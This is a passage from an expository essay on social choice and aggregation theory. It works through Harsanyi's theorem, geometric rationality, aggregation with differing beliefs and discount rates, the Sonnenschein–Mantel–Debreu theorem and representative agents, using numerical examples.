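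Majorities are also consistent when preferences are single-peaked, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose three councillors want to spend £2 million, £3 million and £5 million on the library. A budget of £3 million beats any lower one, because the second and third councillors prefer it, and any higher one, because the first and second do. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite always wins, and the majority's preferences over all the options are transitive.

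Condorcet's voters can't all have single-peaked preferences, whatever order the three sites are placed in along a line. Single-peaked preferences would require that no voter rank the middle site last, but every site is some voter's last choice.

The options in many public decisions can't be arranged along a line. Suppose three councillors have to divide £300,000 among their wards, and each cares only about her own. They start with a division of £150,000, £150,000 and £0. A majority prefers £0, £200,000 and £100,000 to that division, and a majority prefers £100,000, £0 and £200,000 to the second. But a majority also prefers the first division to the third. Majority voting may therefore give a council a consistent ranking of budget sizes but not of the ways to divide a given budget.

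### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's rules use only the order of members' preferences. The economist John Harsanyi assumed more in 1955, and got a positive result. In the version given by Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, each member's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the group's preferences do too, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. It follows that

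u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

for every gamble x, where u₀ is the group's utility and the others are the members'. If the group also ranks x at least as high as y whenever every member does, no weight has to be negative. If it strictly prefers x whenever, in addition, at least one member strictly prefers x, every weight is positive.

Suppose two members and their group have these utilities:

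| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Second member | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Group | 8 | 8 | 7 |

A coin flip between A and B gives each member an expected utility of 5, so both prefer C. The same coin flip gives the group an expected utility of 8, so the group chooses it and overrules them both. The group's numbers look like a reasonable compromise and satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but they aren't a weighted sum of the members' numbers with positive weights. A weighted sum that gives A and B 8 each must weight the members equally, and it would then give C more than 8.

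The proof for two members takes three steps. First, the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever both members are, so its utility for a gamble depends only on the two members' utilities for it. Second, the members and the group all maximise expected utility, so each one's utility for a half-and-half mixture of two gambles is the average of its utilities for the two. Mixtures in other proportions give weighted averages in the same way. Third, a function of two numbers that preserves these averages must be a weighted sum of the numbers, plus a constant.

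In the hospital examples, an undominated plan also maximised a weighted sum, but the weights could differ from one set of plans to the next. Harsanyi's group has to use the same weights for every choice because he assumes that the group already has complete preferences that satisfy independence. A veto committee doesn't have such preferences. No weighted sum fits the pizza committee, even though it respects unanimity.

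McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop that assumption but keep independence. They allow gaps in preferences, as when someone finds fame and love only roughly comparable. If a finite group respects unanimity, its preferences still come from a sum over its members, but each member may contribute a list of numbers instead of one. The total may then be a list too, so the group can have gaps of its own and no single utility function.

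### Groups that nearly respect unanimity

Few groups respect unanimity in every comparison. Nascimento (2026) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that Harsanyi's theorem holds approximately for groups that nearly do. Suppose that whenever every member ranks x at least as high as y, the group's utility for x is at most ε below its utility for y. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, is within ε/2 of the group's utility for every gamble.

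This helps only if ε is small compared with the differences between the group's options. The group with utilities 8, 8 and 7 overrules its members by 1 when it prefers the coin flip to C, and its best and worst options also differ by only 1. The closest weighted sum gives both members a weight of zero and every option a utility of 7.5, so it can't be used to tell which options the group prefers.

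Suppose instead that the group's utilities for A, B and C are 8, 4 and 6. The group goes against its members most when it prefers a 60% chance of A, with B otherwise, to C. The first member is indifferent between these and the second prefers C, but the group's expected utility is 6.4 for the gamble and 6 for C. So ε is 0.4, and some weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, has to be within 0.2 of the group's utility for each option. That sum is 0.4 times the first member's utility plus 3.8, which gives 7.8, 3.8 and 6.2. An observer could fairly describe this group as following its first member and ignoring the second.

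### Where the weights come from

The units of utility are arbitrary. If we double the numbers we use for one member, we have to halve her weight to describe the same group, so the weights alone don't show who has more influence. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights depend on the particular utilities being added, whereas a utilitarian would set the weights, normally as equal, before finding out what anyone wants.

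Mongin answers this by proving the theorem for a rule that covers every possible set of members' utilities. He adds a version of Arrow's independence condition that uses the members' utility numbers instead of their rankings. The same weights then apply whatever the utilities are. But a member whose numbers double gets twice the influence, so someone has to choose units that make members' utilities comparable.

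According to *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, Sen also argued that Harsanyi had not connected von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities with well-being. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. It matters less for whether a group has a utility function, because a function can fit a group's choices without measuring anyone's welfare.

One way to fix the units is to set each member's worst option at 0 and her best at 1. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, shows that the result can then depend on how voters are divided into districts. Suppose one voter ranks x top and y bottom, a second is indifferent among all options, and a third ranks y top and x bottom. If we add up their utilities directly, x and y tie. If the first two voters form a district, the district prefers x and its preferences count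 for two people, so x wins.

Mori proves that no rule can avoid this while satisfying weak Pareto and treating all voters alike and all options alike. The proof covers expected-utility preferences with at least three options, and plain rankings with at least four if the pool of possible voters is infinite. A state that decides through elected representatives may therefore rank its options differently after its boundaries move, even if no voter has changed her mind.

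### A kidney and a hundred cakes

The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967, when he questioned on grounds of fairness whether a group should have to satisfy independence. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ravi and Sue, who need it equally. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. With equal weights, the hospital is indifferent between giving it to Ravi, giving it to Sue and tossing a coin, since the sum is 1 each time. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a chance.

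Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the options are badly described, as in the case of Erna's apple. "Sue gets the kidney after a fair toss" may be better than "Sue gets the kidney because the surgeon likes her". This redescription passes Gustafsson's test, because a rational person could care about the difference. If the patients care about it, fairness is part of their utilities and the weighted sum includes it. If they don't, a hospital that does care breaks Harsanyi's rule that the group is indifferent whenever its members are. A hospital that refuses any redescription has a practical problem, because once the coin has landed for Sue, it prefers tossing again to giving her the kidney.

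The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a group with two members, Alice and Bob, who each care only about how many cakes they get and value every extra cake equally. A weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cakes to whichever of them has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cakes, so even the smallest incentive could move every cake from one to the other. Ngo argues that neither should be happy to join such a group, because nothing in it protects either of them individually.

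A reader replied that someone who values every cake equally wouldn't mind the risk. Suppose Alice and Bob would otherwise get 50 cakes each, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply. If the group supplies only the cheaper one, it might manage 110 cakes. Each then has an even chance of getting 110 cakes, or 55 on average, and prefers this to a certain 50. The all-or-nothing division disappears if each extra cake adds less utility than the last. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights split 100 cakes 50–50, and weights of 2 and 1 split them 80–20.

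Ngo agreed, but said that the reply depends on idealised bargaining. Whoever ends up with no cakes has a strong reason to break the agreement, and both have reasons to lie about their utilities beforehand. He would prefer procedures that each member does best by following, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant proposes that groups multiply their members' expected utilities instead of adding them, and raise each to a power if some members should count for more. For Ravi and Sue, giving the kidney to either one yields 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin yields ½ × ½ = ¼, so the group prefers the toss to both sure options. *Unpacking geometric rationality* explains that this is possible because the group averages each member's utility over the possible outcomes before multiplying. A group that adds expected utilities never prefers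 a mixture to the better of the options in it. Under Garrabrant's rule, Alice and Bob would get 50 cakes each, because 50 × 50 is the largest product they can reach.

Multiplying the members' utilities also removes the need to compare their units. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large and the group's choices stay the same. But each member needs a meaningful zero, such as what she would get if there were no agreement, and moving that zero can change what the group chooses.

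Garrabrant illustrates the cost with a couple who are deciding where to live. With numbers added for illustration, their utilities might be:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Alice and Bob choose the city with the higher product of their utilities, which is 8 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta, so they choose Boston. Then Bob hears about a job in California that he has an 80% chance of getting. They will move there if he gets it, and need to choose between Boston and Atlanta in case he doesn't. With Boston as the backup, Alice's expected utility is 2 and Bob's is 8.8, for a product of 17.6. With Atlanta, Alice's is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of about 18.0. They now choose Atlanta, because Bob already gets so much expected utility from the chance of California. This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California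 to both options reversed their ranking.

A group that maximizes the product of its members' expected utilities chooses as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of them, with each member's weight inversely proportional to her expected utility. Alice's weight is twice Bob's when they choose Boston, and about 3.7 times his when they make Atlanta their backup. Atlanta has a higher weighted sum than Boston only if her weight is more than three times his, so although a weighted sum fits each decision, no single set of weights fits both.

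If Bob doesn't get the job, someone could offer to switch the couple to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they are keeping to a plan that was fair when they made it. One reader objected that they could do better by moving to Boston and having Bob compensate Alice, but Garrabrant assumes no efficient compensation is available. Another suggested listing "Atlanta, after a chance of California" as a separate option, which would let an ordinary utility function fit the couple.

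### Members who disagree about the facts

All of these examples assume that members agree on the odds. When members assign different probabilities to the same events, a group can't always add up their utilities, even if it wants to. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser found that if members' beliefs differ, a group that has its own probabilities and utilities and respects unanimity must have a dictator. Mongin reached similar results in 1995 and 1998.

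To see why, suppose two members have probabilities P₁ and P₂ and utilities u₁ and u₂. Unanimity about bets on a prize they both want forces the group's probabilities to be an average, βP₁ + (1 − β)P₂. Unanimity about gambles with agreed odds forces its utilities to be a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂. The group's expected utility then includes the terms βa₂P₁u₂ and (1 − β)a₁P₂u₁, which combine one member's beliefs with the other's wishes. Neither member judges anything that way. If the members differ in both beliefs and tastes, the group can follow them wherever they agree only if these terms are zero. Unless the group is indifferent to everything, that requires β = 1 and a₂ = 0, or β = 0 and a₁ = 0. In either case, one member supplies both the group's beliefs and its utilities.

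Giving the group more flexible beliefs doesn't solve the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility result for preferences more general than Savage's.

It may be better to ask whether the group should respect every unanimous preference. Suppose two parties are considering an early election. Each would gain 10 units of utility by winning and lose 12 by losing, and each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Both expect to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so both want the election, but only because they disagree about who will win and who should. Whoever wins, their total utility changes by 10 − 12 = −2, so if the group weights the parties equally, no shared estimate of the odds could justify the election.

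Economists call this spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians reach a spurious agreement about a reform even though they share a range of probabilities, from 20% to 80%, rather than holding fixed and opposed estimates. Restricting the unanimity condition so that the group needn't respect such agreements avoids the impossibility. The group can then have a utility function of its own, but it will sometimes refuse what all its members ask for.

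The alternative is to give up fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, it must use each person's beliefs to evaluate how well an action serves that person. It must also shift priority over time towards the person whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes.

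Suppose the two friends who put the chance of rain at 80% and 20% have 100 cakes to share tomorrow, value every cake equally, and start with equal weights of 0.5. If it rains, the first friend's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the first friend counts four times as much and gets all the cakes. If it stays dry, the second friend gets them. Each expects 80 cakes on average, so both prefer this to an equal split of 50 each. If the plan covers more days and both treat each day's weather as independent, a second rainy day makes the ratio of their weights 16 to 1.

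*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents this as an extension of Harsanyi's sum to people who start with different beliefs and expect to learn more. An observer can still fit a single expected-utility function to the friends' joint choices if he lets the value of a cake depend on the weather. But then many different probabilities of rain would fit those choices, as with the farmer who valued money more in a drought. The choices therefore don't reveal any group belief about rain.

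Unlike the election, this bet destroys nothing, because somebody always eats the 100 cakes. But the friends can't both be right to expect 80, and it isn't obvious that a group should permanently favour one member because of a few wet days.

### Members who differ in patience

Time causes a similar problem even when everyone agrees about the facts. Economists often measure patience with a discount factor, which is how much a benefit a year from now is worth compared with the same benefit today. Jackson and Yariv describe a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, who are each consistent over time. Suppose Patience's discount factor is 0.9 and Constantine's is 0.5, and the household weights them equally.

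For the household, a benefit in one year is worth (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 of the same benefit today, and a benefit in two years is worth (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53. The household's discount factor for the second year is therefore 0.53/0.70, or about 0.757. This is higher than the first year's 0.70 because Constantine cares so little about the distant future that most of the value left in the average by the second year comes from Patience.

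The household now has to choose between 100 units of benefit next year and 135 the year after. Today, the first is worth 70 and the second about 71.6, so it plans to wait. A year later, it weights its members equally again. The 100 units are now available immediately, while the 135 units are a year away and worth 0.70 × 135 = 94.5, so it takes the 100. The household has reversed its plan even though Patience wanted to wait both times and Constantine wanted not to. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) gives the general result that any weighted average of different constant discount factors produces this bias towards the present. The same difficulty can arise for a single decision maker who is unsure which discount factor is right.

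The household could avoid reversals by using a factor of 0.70 for every year. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes such a chooser as a fictional representative agent with an average discount factor. But this agent can overrule both members. Suppose a plan gives the household 48 units today, takes away 140 next year and gives it 100 the year after. Patience values the plan at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3, and Constantine values it at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3. At a factor of 0.70, the plan is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the household rejects it.

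Jackson and Yariv prove that if the household judges the future in the same way every year and respects unanimity, it must either reverse some of its plans or follow one member alone.

The household could keep to its original plans by carrying the weights forward instead of resetting them. After one year, Patience would have 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, of the weight, and after two years about 76%. After ten years she would have more than 99%, and the household's long-term plans would reflect her preferences almost entirely.

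## Can a whole economy be treated as one consumer?

Members of a committee or household have to share one outcome, but buyers in a market can each choose something different, and their collective choice is just the total of what they buy. If each buyer's purchases fit a utility function, it seems natural to expect the total to fit one too.

### Two shoppers and one pile of receipts

An invented example shows how this can fail. Rhoda and Len each have £12 a week to spend on rice and lentils. Rhoda wants six bags of rice first and spends the rest on lentils. Len wants six bags of lentils first and spends the rest on rice. In the first week, rice costs £2 a bag and lentils cost £1. In the second week, the prices are swapped.

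| | Week 1 (rice £2, lentils £1) | Week 2 (rice £1, lentils £2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rhoda | 6 rice, 0 lentils | 6 rice, 3 lentils |
| Len | 3 rice, 6 lentils | 0 rice, 6 lentils |
| Total | 9 rice, 6 lentils | 6 rice, 9 lentils |

Both shoppers satisfy GARP. Len's second bundle would have cost only £6 in the first week, so he reveals a preference for his first bundle. But his first bundle would have cost £15 in the second week, when he had only £12, so he never reveals the opposite preference. The same is true of Rhoda with the weeks reversed.

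The totals fail GARP because the pair spends £24 each week when it could have bought the other week's total for £21. An observer who saw only the totals would conclude that the pair preferred more rice in the first week and more lentils in the second. Afriat's efficiency index is 21/24, or 0.875, as if the pair had wasted an eighth of its money.

In fact neither shopper has wasted anything. If they had bought the second week's total in the first week, they would have saved £3, but Len would have gone without the rice he wanted. The contradiction arises because the price change makes Rhoda better off and Len worse off. Rhoda's rice becomes cheap, so she has money left for lentils even though they now cost more. Len's lentils become expensive, so he can't afford any rice even though it now costs less. The totals don't show this shift in spending power, so it looks like a change of taste.

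### Almost any total is possible

Economists usually study total demand through excess demand, which is how much of each good people want at given prices minus how much they already own. For an ordinary consumer, it has three properties that carry over to the total:

- Continuity: a small enough change in prices changes excess demand only slightly.
- Homogeneity: only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.
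- Walras' law: the value of everything people want to buy equals the value of everything they want to sell, because they pay for their purchases by selling other things.

According to the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, only these properties are guaranteed to carry over. *Market Excess Demand Functions* (Sonnenschein, 1972) showed that the total excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices. *Implications of Microeconomic Theory for Community Excess Demand Functions* (Mantel, 1975) surveyed and extended results on Sonnenschein's conjecture that Walras' law is the only significant restriction.

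Kirman states the version that Debreu proved in 1974. For any function of prices with the three properties, and any positive number ε, however small, there is a finite group of consumers whose total excess demand equals that function whenever all prices are above ε. Each consumer starts with some of every good, prefers more to less, and prefers a mixture of two equally good bundles to either one. The theorem is roughly the market counterpart of McGarvey's theorem on majority voting, since both show that almost any collective pattern can come from consistent members.

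Suppose the supply of rice equals demand at £1, £2 and £3. Demand exceeds supply when the price is below £1 or between £2 and £3, and supply exceeds demand when it is between £1 and £2 or above £3. If shortages raise the price and surpluses lower it, a price of £1.90 will fall to £1 and a price of £2.10 will rise to £3. The theorem guarantees that some group of perfectly consistent shoppers behaves like this. If a single ordinary consumer owned all the goods and accounted for all the demand, there would be one stable price. According to Kirman, this is much of the representative agent's appeal.

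Assuming that consumers are more alike doesn't help much. In 1976, Mantel proved that total demand can still respond to prices in almost any way when each consumer divides her spending in the same proportions however rich she is. Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that this is true even if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income.

The theorem lets the mathematician pick the consumers, much as Arrow's theorem allows for every possible set of voters, so it doesn't mean that real markets are this erratic. Yves Balasko objected that the theorem leaves out prices near zero, where we know more about demand, but Kirman doesn't think this affects the main point.

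Greater variety among consumers can also make their total demand better behaved. Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that if each higher income bracket contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for each good falls as its price rises, even if some individuals' demand doesn't. Jean-Michel Grandmont later found that if tastes are spread out enough, total demand can be well behaved even if people don't maximise anything, as long as they stay within their budgets. As tastes spread towards the limit, total demand looks like that of one person who spends a fixed share of her income on each good. A utility function would fit this total very well, although it need not describe anyone in the economy.

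The theorem matters in practice to people who estimate demand. *The Perils of Antitrust Econometrics* (Lozada, 2023) discusses a study of 135 breakfast cereals. Describing how the price of each cereal affects demand for all the others takes 18,358 numbers, far more than the data can determine. Economists reduce the number by assuming that total demand obeys the rules for a single rational consumer. Lozada argues that courts should question this assumption because, in theory, total demand for a product need not fall when its price rises.

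### When only total income matters

In 1953, the economist William Gorman worked out the conditions under which total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on who has the money. Moving a pound from one person to another must then leave total demand unchanged, so the second person must start buying whatever the first stops buying. This has to hold for every pair of people at every level of income, so everyone, rich or poor, must spend an extra pound on the same things.

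As a formula, person i's demand for each good has to be

dᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) yᵢ,

where p stands for the prices and yᵢ is her income. The first part can differ between people, but b(p), the amount of the good she buys with an extra pound, has to be the same for everyone. Total demand is then the sum of the first parts plus b(p) times total income. A graph of what someone buys at each income is called an Engel curve, and Gorman's condition makes everyone's Engel curves straight and parallel.

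Rhoda and Len don't meet this condition. In the first week, Rhoda would spend an extra £2 on two bags of lentils, and Len would spend it on one bag of rice. Moving £2 from Len to Rhoda would therefore change the total from 9 rice and 6 lentils to 8 of each. They would meet the condition if, after buying the necessities each insists on, both spent the rest of their money the same way.

Few people behave like this over a wide range of incomes. A family that can barely afford food will spend an extra £100 very differently from a family that owns two houses. As Lozada explains, economists widely regard straight Engel curves as unrealistic, and it is even less plausible that the curves also pass through zero, which would mean that everyone spends a fixed proportion of income on each good.

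### Who owns the peppers?

Total demand can also fit a utility function if each person's share of total income stays fixed. Kirman mentions a result of this kind for people who each divide their spending in the same proportions whatever their income, though these proportions can differ between people. Alice and Bob, who traded peppers and mushrooms, both spend this way.

Alice's utility is ln p + ½ ln m, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms she owns, and Bob's is ½ ln p + ln m. The logarithms mean that each extra pepper or mushroom adds a little less utility than the last. Suppose the economy has 100 of each. As before, the market's choice depends on who owns the goods. If Alice owns everything, she will give up a mushroom for a pepper, because the swap raises her utility by about 0.005. If Bob owns everything, he will refuse the same swap, because it would lower his utility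 by about 0.005.

Ownership is therefore a hidden state of this market, a fact that affects its choices but doesn't appear in a list of total stocks. We can work out exactly how much it matters. Alice spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one-third of his. If Alice has a share s of the wealth, the two of them together spend (1 + s)/3 of it on peppers. This is how a single consumer would behave with the utility function

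(1 + s) ln P + (2 − s) ln M,

where P and M are the total stocks. With equal stocks, the price of a mushroom is (2 − s)/(1 + s) peppers. This is half a pepper if Alice owns everything, one pepper if she and Bob are equally rich, and two peppers if Bob owns everything.

So the market has a utility function for every value of s, but the function depends on s. If s stays at ½, an observer could watch this market for years without seeing an inconsistent choice. But s can change without anyone's tastes changing. If Alice owns most of the mushrooms and outsiders start paying more for them, she becomes richer relative to Bob, and the market's utility function shifts towards hers.

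Soares's longer list of options, which records who gets each good, removes the contradiction. But Alice would veto a move from "Alice has 100 of each" to "Bob has 100 of each", and Bob would veto the reverse. Like the pizza committee, the market still has a preferential gap, unless its members can make side contracts that close it.

### A representative of the same type

Many economic models give the representative agent the same kind of utility function as the people she represents. If people differ only in how cautious or patient they are, the representative has an intermediate level of caution or patience. Jackson and Yariv investigated when such a representative can exist.

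They write V(x; a) for the utility that someone of type a gets from x, where a might measure her caution. The members have weights λᵢ, which are usually the shares of the population with each type. If people consume different amounts, a representative of type ā has to satisfy

λ₁V(x₁; a₁) + … + λₙV(xₙ; aₙ) = V(λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ; ā)

for every way of allocating goods among them. The left side is the members' average utility, and the right side is the representative's utility for the average amount.

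Jackson and Yariv prove that this is possible only if V(x; a) = c·x + h(a), which means that an extra unit of a good is always worth the same amount to everyone. Suppose two people have equal weights and each gets utility √x from x pounds. If they have £4 each, their average utility is 2. If one has £8 and the other has nothing, it is about 1.4. The average amount is £4 in both cases, so the representative would have to assign both cases the same utility, even though average utility differs. Only linear utilities avoid this, and economists rarely use them because someone with a linear utility function for money doesn't mind risk.

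The condition is less strict when everyone shares the same x, as when a couple has joint savings or a town has one library. The utilities must then have the form V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x), so that people differ only in how heavily they weigh one common component. For example, residents might agree on the library's costs and benefits and disagree only about how much the benefits matter. A representative who gives the benefits an average weight would then represent them all.

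Differences in caution don't fit this form. Jackson and Yariv consider people with the utility function (x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a), where a is between 0 and 1. Economists call a the person's relative risk aversion. Roughly, it determines what percentage of x she would give up to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it, and this percentage stays the same however large x is. Suppose a couple has parameters of 0.25 and 0.75 and weights their utilities equally. The couple's risk aversion is then

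(0.25x^(−0.25) + 0.75x^(−0.75)) / (x^(−0.25) + x^(−0.75)).

The couple's risk aversion is 0.5 at x = 1 but 0.35 at x = 16. The more cautious partner's marginal utility falls faster, so her caution matters less to the couple as they get richer. They would pay about 0.25% of what they have to avoid the gamble at x = 1, but only about 0.175% at x = 16. An economist who represented them by one person with a constant risk aversion of 0.5 would overestimate what they would pay at x = 16.

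Despite the title of Jackson and Yariv's paper, the couple does have a utility function, the average of the partners' utilities. It is concave like theirs, so the couple dislikes risk. Jackson and Yariv acknowledge that a group that shares its consumption always has a representative if any concave function is allowed. Their theorem rules out a representative whose utility function belongs to the same narrow family as the members', so it is a much stronger objection to particular economic models than to the idea that a group can have a utility function.

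### Weights taken from the market

In a competitive equilibrium, prices are such that everyone buys the best bundle she can afford and supply equals demand for every good. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that under standard conditions, including concave utilities, such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Each member's weight is 1 divided by the utility she would get from an extra pound, so richer people usually have larger weights.

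In equilibrium, someone's utility from a little more of a good she buys equals its price times her utility from an extra pound. Multiplying by her weight leaves just the price. Since everyone faces the same prices, moving a little of any good from one person to another doesn't change the weighted sum. If the utilities are concave, the sum is therefore as large as the economy's resources allow.

For Alice and Bob, the weights are proportional to their wealth. If they each start with 50 peppers and 50 mushrooms, then one mushroom trades for one pepper, and Alice ends up with about 67 peppers and 33 mushrooms while Bob ends up with the reverse. This allocation maximises the sum of their utilities with equal weights. If Alice instead starts with three-quarters of everything, trade leads to the allocation that maximises a sum in which her utility counts three times as much as Bob's.

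Harsanyi's group also maximised a weighted sum, but it used the same weights for every choice, whereas Negishi's weights depend on what people own and what it is worth. The sum also doesn't tell us which changes people in the market would accept. With equal weights, the sum rises if we go from Alice owning everything to Alice and Bob having 50 of each, but Alice would never agree to that change.

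In 1982, the finance economist George Constantinides applied a similar idea to investors. He assumed complete markets, in which people can buy and sell claims that pay out in any possible event. If investors agree on the probabilities and maximise expected utility, there is a representative investor who would be content to hold all the assets in the economy at their actual prices. Her utility for total output C is the largest weighted sum of the investors' utilities that can be achieved by dividing C among them.

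Suppose a bold investor's utility from consuming c is 2√c, a cautious investor's is ln c, and the two utilities are weighted equally. The weighted sum is largest when the cautious investor's consumption is the square root of the bold investor's.

| Total output | Bold investor gets | Cautious investor gets | Representative's relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
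| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.56 |

The cautious investor gets more in bad years, and the bold investor gets most of the extra output in good years. The bold investor has a constant relative risk aversion of 0.5 and the cautious one has a constant 1, but the representative's relative risk aversion depends on output. Constantinides's result is compatible with Jackson and Yariv's because a representative exists but isn't of the same type as the investors.

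Complete markets are a demanding assumption, since most people can't, for example, buy insurance against a disappointing career. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, built a model in which such markets are missing and people can't freely adjust how much they work. They found that a single household's choices could explain the resulting aggregate employment, consumption and wages only if its utility function was non-concave or unstable. They say economists often find the same when they fit a single household to American data.

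### When the representative misleads

Kirman points out that a representative built from one equilibrium may no longer represent the economy after a change in policy. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally rich and the economy has 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms. A representative who fits this market would value a mushroom at one pepper. If a tax then moves wealth to Bob until Alice has a quarter of the total, we would use this representative to predict the same price, because the total stocks are the same, but a mushroom will now cost 1.4 peppers. Kirman cites a study by Kupiec and Sharpe of rules that limit borrowing to buy shares. Because the rules affected only some investors, predictions based on the representative from before the change were misleading.

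A representative consumer may also disagree with everyone she represents. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison with two people who each receive a fixed share of total income. A single representative consumer's utility function fits their total demand perfectly. Yet she prefers the total they buy in one situation to the total they buy in another, while both of them prefer what they each buy in the second.

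An observer couldn't discover this disagreement from two purchases. If both people prefer what they get in the second situation, neither could have afforded it in the first. The second total therefore cost more than the first at the first situation's prices, so choosing the first total reveals no preference between them. An observer can detect the disagreement only by working out the representative's full ranking from total demand at many prices. Better data would thus help the observer predict what the pair will buy, but not judge whether a policy is good for them. Kirman complains that macroeconomists often treat the representative's welfare as if it were society's.

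When a model with a representative agent doesn't fit the data, it is also hard to tell why. The theory of how people behave may be wrong, or it may be wrong to treat them as one person. For example, total consumption in the United States responds less to changes in income than a leading theory of saving predicts. Economists devised several elaborate explanations of how one consumer might interpret changes in her income. Kirman prefers a model by Richard Clarida in which everyone follows the original theory but people differ in age, and some are saving for retirement. Total consumption in this model is about as smooth as in the real data.

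### Betting against a whole market

These objections concern prediction and welfare. There is a separate argument that markets must behave like one rational chooser because somebody would otherwise take their money. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and Bob thinks it is 0.3. A bookmaker can sell each of them, for $0.65, a ticket that pays $1 if the weather they expect occurs. He collects $1.30 and pays out $1, so he makes $0.30 whether or not it rains.

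But Alice and Bob would do better to bet with each other. Suppose each has $100 and a utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth. They agree that Bob will pay Alice $40 if it rains and Alice will pay Bob $40 if it stays dry. Alice will then have $140 if it rains and $60 if it doesn't, so an extra dollar is worth less to her if it rains. She still thinks the probability of rain is 0.7, but she will now pay only about $0.50 for a small ticket on rain. Bob will also pay only about $0.50 for a small ticket on dry weather, so the bookmaker can't sell either of them a ticket for $0.65.

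Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, explain this with risk-neutral probabilities. A person's risk-neutral probability for an event is the probability she gives it times the utility an extra dollar would bring her if it happened, scaled so that her figures for all the possible events add up to 1. After the bet, Alice's unscaled figures are 0.7/140 for rain and 0.3/60 for dry weather. These are equal, so her risk-neutral probabilities are both 0.5, and so are Bob's. An outsider who sees only small bets can't tell that they disagree about the weather.

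Real people usually have a range of prices at which they won't bet either way. Suppose Alice will buy rain tickets for up to $0.55 and sell them for $0.75 or more, while Bob will buy for up to $0.40 and sell for $0.60 or more. Nau and McCardle prove that nobody can make a guaranteed profit from a group exactly when there are risk-neutral probabilities that fit within every member's range. Here, any probability of rain from 0.55 to 0.60 fits. Treated as one trader, the group will buy for up to $0.55 and sell for $0.60 or more, so its range is narrower than either member's.

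Adding members to a veto committee can only create more gaps in its preferences, because the committee needs everyone's consent. Adding traders to a market has the opposite effect. Any trader can accept an offer on her own, so a new trader can only narrow the range of prices at which nobody will trade. Nau and McCardle describe the market as generally more complete in its rationality than the individuals in it.

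Its odds still depend on who has the money. If Alice were three times as rich as Bob, the price of a rain ticket would be $0.60 instead of $0.50. If they start with $100 each and Alice wins $40 from Bob on a rainy day, she has $140 and he has $60, and the next day's price is $0.58 even if neither has changed their mind about the chance of rain. The market seems to learn from the rain although neither Alice nor Bob does. The weights shifted in the same way in Critch's example, where friends shared cakes according to who had predicted the weather better.

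Nau and McCardle prove a similar result for ordinary goods. Before Alice and Bob trade their 50 peppers and 50 mushrooms, Alice would give up almost two mushrooms for another pepper, and Bob would give up a pepper for just over half a mushroom. A middleman could buy peppers from Bob, sell them to Alice, and keep the difference. He can no longer do this once both value a pepper at one mushroom.

In general, an outsider can extract nothing from an economy if and only if there are prices at which nobody wants to trade further. The proof doesn't assume that members have complete or transitive preferences, so an economy can be unexploitable even if its members have no utility functions. Being unexploitable also doesn't give the economy a fixed utility function over total stocks.

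### Players who can't be pumped

Nau and McCardle (1990) also apply this reasoning to games in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*. They imagine an outsider who makes small bets with the players about what will happen. A player who chooses one strategy over another should accept a bet that pays her the difference between what the two strategies would earn, whatever the others do. An outcome is jointly coherent if no combination of these bets makes the outsider money in that outcome without risking a loss in any other.

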